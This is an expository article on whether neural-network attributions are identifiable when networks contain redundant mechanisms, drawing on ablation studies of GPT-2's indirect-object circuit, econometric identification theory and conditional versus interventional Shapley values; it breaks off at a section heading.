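# Identifying attributions in neural networks with redundant mechanisms

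## Background: attribution, removal and redundancy

An attribution is a number or label that describes how much a part of a neural network, or a part of its input, contributed to an output. When a bank's model refuses a loan, an attribution might assign most of the refusal to the applicant's income. When a language model finishes a sentence with the right name, an attribution might trace the name to three of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers use attributions to decide which part of a model to edit or prune, and to check whether a model that behaves well does so for acceptable reasons. Outputs alone are not enough for that check, because two networks can compute exactly the same function in different ways. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point.

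Attribution is harder when a network has redundancy, meaning that more than one mechanism can sustain the same behaviour. If an analyst removes one of these mechanisms, the output barely changes. Redundancy also leads attribution methods to give conflicting results, even when their results match on a simpler network.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens next. At each token position the model keeps a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer computes an output from the current total and adds it back, so the residual stream at any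 depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head gives a weight to each token up to the current one (in the jargon, it "attends" to them) and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the total. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply sum. MLP layers, short for multilayer perceptron, work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, each of which computes a single number and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP in each, so that for this model

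final state = embedding + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs.

The input also has parts, called input features. These are the tokens of a prompt, the pixels of an image or, in a lender's model, the applicant's income and credit record. Inside the model, an edge is the link by which one component's output forms part of a later component's input. Because all outputs pass through the same running total, each component has an edge to every component in later layers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with roughly 32,500 edges. A circuit is a small subset of these components and edges that someone proposes as the mechanism of a particular behaviour.

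With a sum of 157 terms, researchers can read each component's contribution directly off its own term, a method called direct logit attribution. But each term depends on the terms before it. A head in layer 8 may add almost nothing to the score of the right name and still determine which name a head in layer 10 copies. The model also rescales the final total by a factor that depends on the whole total, so the total splits cleanly into terms only if the analyst holds that factor fixed, as *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) does. The terms show what each component added on a particular run. To learn what would have happened without a component, researchers have to run the model again and intervene on that component.

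### Removing a part

Ablation, or knockout, is the simplest intervention. The analyst overwrites a component's output during a run and records how the model's output changes. The replacement may be zero or the component's average output over some set of inputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) and other reviews call the second method mean ablation.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and inserting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", those activations carried information about the landmark. The patch doesn't change what the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location.

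Both techniques rely on the reasoning, stated in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), that if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing causally. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to David Hume and to David Lewis, who gave it a modern form in 1973. In Lewis's account, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it.

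Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is enough for causation but that causation does not require it. On this theory, a change after an ablation is evidence that the ablated part mattered, but the absence of a change is not evidence that it didn't. Analysts routinely treat it as evidence anyway. ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that searches for circuits automatically, removes edges one at a time and keeps only those whose removal affects the task by more than a threshold. It therefore discards edges whose loss the rest of the network compensates for, along with edges that do nothing.

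### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example of this problem comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which investigated how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In the paper's example, Mary and John have gone to the store together, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, meaning the logit of the correct name minus that of the other, was 3.56.

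A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps, working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes the signal from one component to a chosen receiver and leaves that component's other routes alone. Three heads, which they called name movers, did most to raise the right name above the wrong one. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head, counting from zero. Each attends strongly to the indirect object and copies what it attends to. In a test on names in general, all three had the name they were given among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

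In earlier layers, four "S-inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and other heads detect the repetition. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these keep the model's predictions from being overconfident. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and it reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated.

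Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, mostly to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the reasoning of the previous section implies that these heads are indispensable. Path patching on the damaged model then revealed other heads that were now supplying the name, and they named the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these look much like ordinary name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

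Wang and colleagues guessed that models have such parts because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards robustness to their loss. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers compensate for ablated attention layers even in language models trained without it.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and the findings about its name movers describe only one trained model. He et al. compared ten training runs of another language model, which differed only in random seed, and found that networks of comparable accuracy used one, two, or at least three attention heads for the same task. Gupta et al. studied IOI-style retrieval in models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that the rest of the network compensates for a smaller share of the loss in large models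 than in small ones. Still, IOI has become one of the field's most common benchmarks, and it is useful here because researchers have documented both the heads that normally perform the task and the heads that take over from them.

### Shares, overdetermination and backups

"Several parts do the same job" can describe quite different situations, and they differ in what the parts are doing before anyone removes anything.

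Sometimes each component contributes part of an effect, as when several taps fill a bath and closing one slows the filling by that tap's flow. Such components are not redundant in the strict sense, and removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Mueller thinks multiple causes in neural networks usually work this way. But partial contributions can look like redundancy if the analyst records only whether the answer changed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines vision-language models when the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In one of them, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promote the learned answer. For 85.5% of the examples in which ablating the whole group flipped the answer, no single-head ablation flipped it. Yet single-head ablations reduced the margin between the two answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads were making partial contributions.

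Overdetermination is a different case, in which two causes occur together and either would have been enough. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, so by the removal test neither of them broke it. Mueller takes this example from the philosophical literature and describes how a network could reproduce it. Suppose two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, and either input alone drives it close to its ceiling. Ablating one input at a time then barely changes the third neuron's response, so the test identifies neither input as a cause.

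Researchers disagree about how often this happens in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in one, although pruning and distillation show that redundancy in general is common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead describes overdetermined structures as prevalent. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since *Dead Salmons* applies "overdetermined" to any set of independently sufficient pathways and counts the hydra effect as an example. Chen and colleagues make a stronger substantive claim. They found nearly separate subgraphs of GPT-2 that each perform IOI with the rest of the network switched off, and they regard this as a feature of the model's normal operation. The experiment shows that each subgraph can do the task alone, but evidence from the intact model is needed to show that the subgraphs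 do it simultaneously there.

Whether parts of a network look redundant probably also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to select perfectly redundant modules, but more likely to produce parts that look redundant on a narrow subset of the training data. Mueller gives the example of a neuron for geographical terms and a neuron for political terms, both of which feed a neuron that predicts country names. The two may be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but have different effects on a wider set.

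In the remaining situation, one part acts, and another would act if the first did not. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a lender who refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, and so never checks her credit, which is bad. Her gender caused the refusal, and her credit record played no part in it. Had she been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused the loan anyway. A test based only on whether the outcome would have changed therefore clears the lender of discrimination. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classifies the backup name movers as a case of it.

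In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the parts which appear to switch on after an ablation were already active, working against the part that was removed. Once that part is gone, their opposition stops, which looks like help. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fit this description. If they are right, those heads were not idle backups, but the loss measured in a removal test still understates what the removed part was contributing.

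A toy network with two parts, A and B, and a normal output of 10 shows what removal can and cannot reveal.

| Situation | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds a share | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Both sufficient, both acting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A acts, B is a perfect backup | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The lower two rows are identical, so someone who sees only outputs could try every combination of removals and still not know whether B had been working all along or had been idle until A was removed. To find out, they would have to look inside the network and see whether B's activity, or its effect on later components, changes when A is removed. Mueller expects simple ablation to find the component that normally acts. It will, to the extent that the backup fails to compensate fully, and real backups are seldom perfect.

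Measured by removal, A contributes zero in both of those rows, as would a component that affects nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so long as the rest of the model is intact. The opposite experiment restores one component in an otherwise corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this brings the behaviour back when either of two components is enough, so by this test A contributes all 10. Splitting the credit evenly gives 5, and all three figures are arithmetically correct.

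A large effect is not conclusive either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful patch does not establish that the patched components are necessary, or that they are the only mechanism. Statisticians would ask whether the quantity is identified, which roughly means that everything the analyst could observe leaves only one possible value. If removing a part changes nothing, we can ask whether the part contributed nothing, and whether that question has only one answer.

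## Stating the quantity and what is known

For about a century, economists have asked when only one answer to a question fits the data. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) counted more than two dozen terms for identification in economists' writings and proposed a general definition. In this definition, θ is the quantity someone wants to know, φ is everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and the model is the set of assumptions about how the data arise. θ is identified if, given the model, only one value of θ is consistent with φ.

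A drug trial shows why the definition includes the model. Here φ includes the average outcome among people who took the drug and among people who didn't. If a coin flip determined who took the drug, its average effect is the difference between the two averages. If people chose for themselves, the same averages are consistent with many different effects, because healthier people may have been more willing to take it.

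The word "unlimited" matters because more data will improve a noisy estimate from a small sample, but some questions would stay open even with infinitely many observations. Koopmans (1949) reserved the word "identification" for those questions in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*.

### Supply, demand and a prankster

Koopmans began with a market in which an economist sees only prices and quantities. In each period a demand line and a supply line cross, and the crossing point is all that anyone records. With numbers added for illustration, let the true lines be

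demand: q = 10 − p + u
supply: q = 2 + p + v

where q is the quantity, p is the price, and u and v are unobserved shocks that average zero. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows these equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second gives q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3. This is also a falling line with a shock that averages zero, so the prankster can present it as demand. Two fifths of the first plus three fifths of the second gives a rising line, q = 26/5 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5, which can pass for supply.

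The false pair fits every recorded price and quantity exactly as well as the true pair. The true demand line implies that buyers take one unit less when the price rises by one, while the false line implies that they take a third of a unit less. These two slopes are observationally equivalent, meaning that they differ but some possible φ is compatible with both. A quantity is identified when no two of its possible values are observationally equivalent.

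Now suppose that rainfall affects how much farmers supply but has no direct effect on buyers. Any mixture of the two equations then contains rainfall, which the model excludes from demand, so a mixture can no longer pass for the demand equation. On a graph, rainfall shifts the supply line back and forth, and the crossing points trace out the demand line. A mixture can still pass for the supply equation, however, and if rainfall has no effect on supply, demand is unidentified again. To identify demand, the economist needs both the assumption that rainfall doesn't directly affect buyers and actual variation in supply caused by rainfall.

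Some quantities in a model can be identified even when others cannot. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The data determine the ratio of the two coefficients, but not either coefficient on its own.

Data may also narrow a quantity to a range, in which case the quantity is set-identified. Lewbel's example is a survey that records only the share of each household's budget spent on food. If the average is 30%, the average share spent on clothing must lie between 0 and 70%. A range is enough for some purposes. For example, if the range for a component's contribution excludes zero, the component contributed something.

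Analysts sometimes fix an unidentified number by convention, which econometricians call a normalisation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, and an unknown increasing function turns the score into a probability of buying a product. Doubling every weight and adjusting the function to match leaves all predictions unchanged, so the analyst can set the first weight to 1. Lewbel calls a normalisation "free" if it changes nothing the analyst cares about. This one is free for predicting purchases, but not if the score is supposed to be the number of dollars the person would pay.

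Neural networks have similar arbitrary scales. If a neuron passes on its input when positive and outputs zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's activation doubles, but the effect of ablating it stays the same. A ranking of neurons by activation size therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale, unlike a ranking by ablation effect.

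### Identification without probability distributions

Standard textbook definitions of identification concern the parameters of a probability distribution, which are identified if different values always give different distributions. This fits an attribution badly because a trained network is a single fixed object, and an experiment on it may involve no randomness.

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, define identification without relying on parameters. They start from a "statistical universe", the collection of all objects that might be the one under study. One mapping takes each object to what the analyst would observe, and another takes it to the quantity the analyst wants. The quantity is identified at an observation if it has the same value for every object that would produce that observation.

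For an attribution, the universe is the set of networks that the analyst has not ruled out. The first mapping gives a network's results on all available experiments, and the second gives its attribution. Basse and Bojinov also distinguish identification at one observation from identification everywhere. In the rainfall example, demand is identified in a market where rain visibly moves supply, but not in one where it doesn't. Someone who studies a single trained network needs identification only at the results that network produces.

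### Two inputs that always match

The simplest case of redundancy is a regression with two identical inputs. Suppose that

y = θ1·x1 + θ2·x2

and that x1 = x2 in every observation. Then y = (θ1 + θ2)·x1. If y is always ten times x1, the sum θ1 + θ2 is 10, and the data hold no further information about the two coefficients. The pairs (10, 0), (5, 5), (0, 10) and (110, −100) all fit perfectly, because adding any number to θ1 and subtracting it from θ2 changes nothing. So θ1 could be any number whatever. If the model rules out negative coefficients, θ1 is set-identified and lies between 0 and 10.

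Software will often return an answer anyway, commonly by picking the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (5, 5). If x2 is recorded in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger. The same rule then assigns about 0.1 of the 10 to x1 and about 9.9 to x2, even though only the units have changed.

An equal split is a normalisation that doesn't affect predictions as long as x1 and x2 match, since every pair (θ1, θ2) that adds up to 10 gives the same predictions. The split does matter for predicting what happens if x1 rises alone, because (5, 5) predicts half the change that (10, 0) does. A single noiseless observation with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would determine the split, because y would equal θ1. Like the rainfall, this observation changes one part of the system without the other.

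### A ladder of knowable information

What an analyst can learn about a network depends on what the analyst can do to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does.

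The table lists six versions of φ for a neural network. Each adds to the ones above it.

| Knowable information | Attribution questions with one answer | A question still open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the data | How outputs differ between inputs found in the data | The separate effects of features that always vary together |
| Outputs on all inputs | The effect of any stated change to the input | Which components produced the output |
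| Activations in the intact run | How active each component was, and which behaviours its activity accompanies | What would happen if its activity changed |
| Single ablations | The effect of removing each component with the others present | The effect of removing two at once |
| All joint ablations | The effect of removing any set, and any stated formula built from these effects | The effect of interventions outside this family, such as a different replacement value |
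| The weights | Anything defined as a computation on the network | Anything without such a definition |

The first two rows are the same case as the collinear regression. If all of a lender's high-income applicants also have good credit records, a model that uses only income and a model that uses both can agree on every applicant in the data. An auditor who is allowed to submit invented applicants can tell the two models apart by submitting one with a high income and a bad credit record, but this test does not identify the mechanism inside the model.

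Recording activations shows what was active, but not what an intervention would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove this for sparse autoencoder features in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as combinations of thousands of simpler features. Analysts usually select features whose activity accompanies a behaviour, then try to change the behaviour by boosting or ablating them.

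The proof works much like Koopmans's prankster. Let F be the function that turns activations into an output. Take any direction ζ along which the recorded activations never vary, and any recorded activation x₁, and define

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁).

The added term is zero at every recorded activation, so F′ reproduces all the observations. But if an intervention shifts the activations by ū on average, F and F′ predict effects that differ by ū·ζ. If ū has any component outside the recorded variation, a suitable ζ can make this difference any number, so the observations do not determine the size or sign of the effect. In the regression with two identical inputs, the direction without variation is the one in which x1 rises and x2 falls.

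The condition is easy to meet in practice. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts per group, so the recorded activations in each group could vary in at most ten dimensions. Almost all of a typical intervention lay outside those dimensions. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

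Guo and colleagues picked that example after the fact, but their overall results show the same pattern. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, predictions from the model's gradients, which require access to its weights, had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had some effect. A linear probe, a simple regression on recorded activations, predicted the right sign for only 17–35%. The probe may have done worse partly because it used only the last token position, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions.

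### From single to joint ablations

A single ablation directly measures how much the output changes when one component is removed and the others stay. It doesn't show what happens when two are removed together. In the toy network of the previous section, even if removing A or B alone changes nothing, the output after removing both could be either 0 or 10.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this gap for outputs that are cubic polynomials in the components' activity, when the components connect in the simplest way, by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Single-component patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of such polynomials with two components, and 71.4% with five.

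Counting terms gives the same figures. If x1 and x2 are the departures of two components' activity from their normal levels, a cubic polynomial in x1 and x2 has ten terms, three of which contain both variables: x1x2, x1²x2 and x1x2². All three are zero when only one component departs from normal. With five variables, 40 of the 56 terms contain more than one variable.

The problem was less severe in the paper's measurements, where single-component patching always had some sensitivity to the interactions tested. But in 171 of 185 cases, along the interaction that the connection predicted, the mean squared difference between rival hypotheses was over ten times larger with both components changed than with only one changed.

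*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the standard patching effect combines a component's own effect with interaction terms, which measure how far that effect depends on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, these terms hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. The interaction terms become negligible when the model is nearly affine between the normal and the patched activations. A single patch therefore identifies the effect of changing a component with the others in their present state. This is easy to misread as an effect that holds whatever state the others are in, which a single patch does not identify.

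Joint ablations close the gap but can require far too many runs of the model. As *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out, a complete causal account of n components needs an intervention on every subset, or 2ⁿ runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs per prompt. This is infeasible, so analysts have to assume that most combinations have no unexpected effects.

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats such assumptions as something to test. If effects simply add up, an intervention that changes heads 2 and 5 by amounts a2 and a5 moves the output by

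a2·x2 + a5·x5

where x2 and x5 are now the effects of the two heads. One such experiment gives only a weighted sum. Several experiments with different weights give several equations, which the analyst can solve for the separate effects. If every experiment changed both heads by the same amount, the analyst would be back with two inputs that always match.

When the effects of heads aren't additive, the analyst can include a term for each pair of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, far fewer than its 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of heads. Erramilli recommends starting with the additive model, checking its predictions on interventions it was not fitted to, and adding pair terms only if those predictions fail.

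Pair terms were needed in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Of the three cross-group pairs tested, the one linking the name movers with the heads that lower the correct answer's logit improved predictions most. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, an additive model of refusals explained 98.3% of the variance in new interventions, and adding pair terms brought no detectable gain. An analyst can therefore sometimes justify leaving out pair terms, but only for the interventions and behaviour tested.

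### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

While the ladder above ranks information, Joshi and colleagues rank claims, using three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They argue that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

At the lowest level, a classifier predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that causes both the activations and the refusal. At the second level, overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about these interventions on these prompts, but doesn't show whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

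The third level concerns a single occasion. For example, after a particular prompt has tricked the model into complying, someone might ask whether it would have refused if a certain activation had been different. Pearl answers such questions by first inferring the unseen circumstances of the original event, then making the change, and finally working out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because the other two need a structural model, which is a set of equations describing how the variables depend on one another.

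This seems too strict for claims about activations. A trained network already is such a set of equations, and the unseen circumstances are the prompt and any random numbers used in sampling. Rerunning the same prompt with the same random numbers and one altered activation answers the question as asked. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Nobody has equations that connect "recognising harm" to particular activations, and different ways of connecting them could give different answers. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers as open.

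Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Language models did most of the annotating, and the study was a pilot, so the fraction is approximate. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments. For example, saying that a model "encodes" information may mean that a classifier can detect the information or that the model uses it.

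Even a claim that matches the level of its evidence may lack a unique answer, since several circuits can pass the same intervention test.

### When the weights are known

One might object that none of this applies when the analyst has the network's weights. Economists cannot observe a market's demand equation directly, but anyone with the weights can compute every activation, gradient and ablation. In Basse and Bojinov's terms, the universe contains only that one network, so any function of the network has only one possible value.

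This is correct for any quantity defined as a computation on the network. Guo and colleagues likewise say of their own result that recorded activations do not determine the effect of an intervention, but the gradients of the fixed model do determine the first-order effect on each prompt.

In practice, many auditors have no access to the weights, and those who do seldom compute everything the weights allow. An analyst who has the weights but runs only single ablations cannot identify backups, even though the answer could be computed from the weights. Lewbel describes a similar case, in which a procedure for estimating an average depends only on the average's absolute value, so it cannot distinguish 5 from −5 even though the data could.

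The other limit is that "the contribution of head h" is not defined precisely enough to compute. It doesn't specify what replaces the head's output, whether later components may react, or whether the other heads are present. Erramilli also considers the choice of heads as units to be the experimenter's hypothesis, not proof that the model's computation divides that way. In the toy network with two sufficient parts, A's contribution was 0, 10 or 5, depending on the rule. Someone with the weights can confirm all three figures but still has no reason to call any one of them the contribution.

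An attribution can lack a single correct value because θ is well defined but φ does not contain enough information to determine it, or because nobody has defined θ. The two cases can look the same. In the regression with matching inputs, a split of (5, 5) is a guess about how much y would change if x1 rose alone, which an experiment could prove wrong. In the toy network, all the facts are already known, and the split of 5 and 5 is a rule for sharing credit. Someone could argue that the rule is poor for a given purpose, but no experiment could prove it wrong.

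To separate the cases, the analyst can ask whether the question would have an answer given the weights and unlimited computing time. If it would, the analyst can seek better access, run more informative experiments, add an assumption and defend it, or report a range. If it would not, the analyst has to specify what the number is supposed to measure, because more experiments will only produce more numbers to choose from.

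For head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, a sufficient definition might be the fall in the average logit difference over a stated set of prompts when the analyst replaces the head's output with its average over those prompts, leaves all other heads in place and lets later components recompute. Given the weights, this quantity has exactly one value. The definition also makes its assumptions explicit, which is unusual. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found no dedicated statement of identification assumptions in any paper they audited. Changing any clause of the definition gives a different quantity, so two analysts using different definitions can report different numbers for head 9.9 and both be right.

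## Choosing how absent input features are filled in

A lender's model can't score an application with the income left blank. To find out how much income contributed to a refusal, an analyst has to give the model other incomes and compare the results, so any definition of income's contribution needs a rule for choosing those incomes. When features are correlated, the two most common rules can lead to different conclusions about whether a feature contributed at all. Researchers have argued over these rules since at least 2019.

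### The Shapley value

Most of the argument concerns the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for a team to share what its members earn together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let v(S) be what a group S earns without the others. The function v is the value function. With n players, the share of player i is

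Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds on joining S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore what i adds on arrival, averaged over all orders. Two players can arrive in only two orders, so for them

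Shapley(1) = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four axioms that usually justify this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Additivity: if two games are merged by adding their earnings, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

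Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Additivity is the hardest of them to justify as a principle of fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a game theory textbook calls it "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules can satisfy the remaining three.

To apply the formula to a model, analysts treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. But a model f doesn't come with a value function v, so analysts have to decide what the output is when only some features are present. The uniqueness theorem gives one set of shares for each v but doesn't determine which v to use, hence the title of a 2019 paper by Sundararajan and Najmi, *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

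The simplest choice is to replace every absent feature with a fixed baseline, such as zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues use a linear model that takes height, weight and gender to show that this can be arbitrary. With a baseline of zero, the same man and the same prediction give gender an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1.

### Conditional and interventional values

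Instead of a single baseline, most analysts average over many substitutes. Let X be a random input from the data, x the input to explain, and x_S the values of the features in S. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

the average output over inputs that share the present features with x. If the present feature is a high income, the analyst draws credit records only from people with high incomes.

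The interventional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where X_rest stands for the absent features, drawn together from the whole data set regardless of x_S. The high income may now be combined with anybody's credit record. Some papers call the two rules "observational" and "marginal", or "on-manifold" and "off-manifold", the data manifold being the region of possible inputs in which real data lie.

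The rules agree if the features are independent. To see how they differ otherwise, take the model f = x1, which ignores x2. Suppose both features are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and the input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1.

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under the interventional rule, x1 keeps its overall average of 0 when x2 is present. Under the conditional rule, the analyst averages over inputs with x2 = 1, and among these x1 averages 0.9. The two-player formula then gives

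interventional: x1 receives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and x2 receives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional: x1 receives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55, and x2 receives ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45.

With a correlation of ρ, the conditional shares are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so they approach an equal split as ρ approaches 1.

In the next example, x1 and x2 are always equal, as in the previous section's regression. Their average is 0, and the input is still at 1. The four models below give identical outputs on every input in the data.

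| Model | Interventional values of x1 and x2 | Conditional values of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 10·x1 − 9·x2 | 10 and −9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The conditional values match because the conditional rule averages only over real inputs, where the models give the same outputs. The interventional rule also uses inputs such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, where the outputs differ. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the same point about any term that equals zero throughout the data, such as x1 − x2 here. As in Guo and colleagues' proof, adding the term to a model doesn't change its predictions on real inputs, so the conditional values stay the same, but the interventional values can change.

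An analyst who knows how the features are distributed can therefore identify conditional values from the model's outputs on the data. Identifying interventional values also requires outputs on inputs that never occur, such as invented applications.

"Outputs on the data" has to include outputs on rare cases. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, prove that if two models are known to be close only on a region with probability less than one, their conditional Shapley values can differ by any amount. For example, two models can agree on 99% of applicants and have outputs that differ by any amount on the remaining 1%, and the conditional averages include those applicants.

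### The case for intervention

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) starts from the fact that a model's inputs cause its output. It distinguishes an applicant's real income from the number in the income field. Real income and credit history may affect each other or share a cause, but the fields that record them do not affect each other, and an analyst can change one without changing the other.

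Pearl writes do(X_S = x_S) for setting features to given values, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Observing a high income makes us expect a better credit record, so a conditional average mixes the effects of the income and credit fields. Typing a high income into the form doesn't change what we expect in the other fields, so they should keep their usual joint distribution, as they do under the interventional rule.

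The best-known objection to conditional values is that they credit features the model never uses, like the 0.45 for x2 above. Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the dummy axiom because the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model. If x2 alone raises v from 0 to 0.9, x2 is not a dummy in that game. The theorem still holds, but a nonzero conditional value doesn't show that the model depends on the feature.

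SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, added to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined their quantity with conditional averages. Because these averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by drawing the absent features independently of the present ones, which produces interventional values instead. Janzing and colleagues thought these interventional values were better than the conditional ones, and they wrote partly to discourage others from making the approximation closer to the conditional averages.

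Rozenfeld also argues that the conditional rule treats a correlation as if it were causation in both directions at once, and that analysts shouldn't use it when features are correlated. The argument uses the "asymmetric" Shapley values proposed by Frye, Rowat and Feige, which count only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. In the example with correlation 0.9, if x1 causes x2, x1 arrives first and receives 1, which leaves 0 for x2. If x2 causes x1, x2 arrives first and receives 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for x1. Averaging the two cases gives 0.55 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, which are the conditional values.

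The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the shares are supposed to be causal. Defenders of conditional values mostly want them to measure information.

### The case for staying on the data

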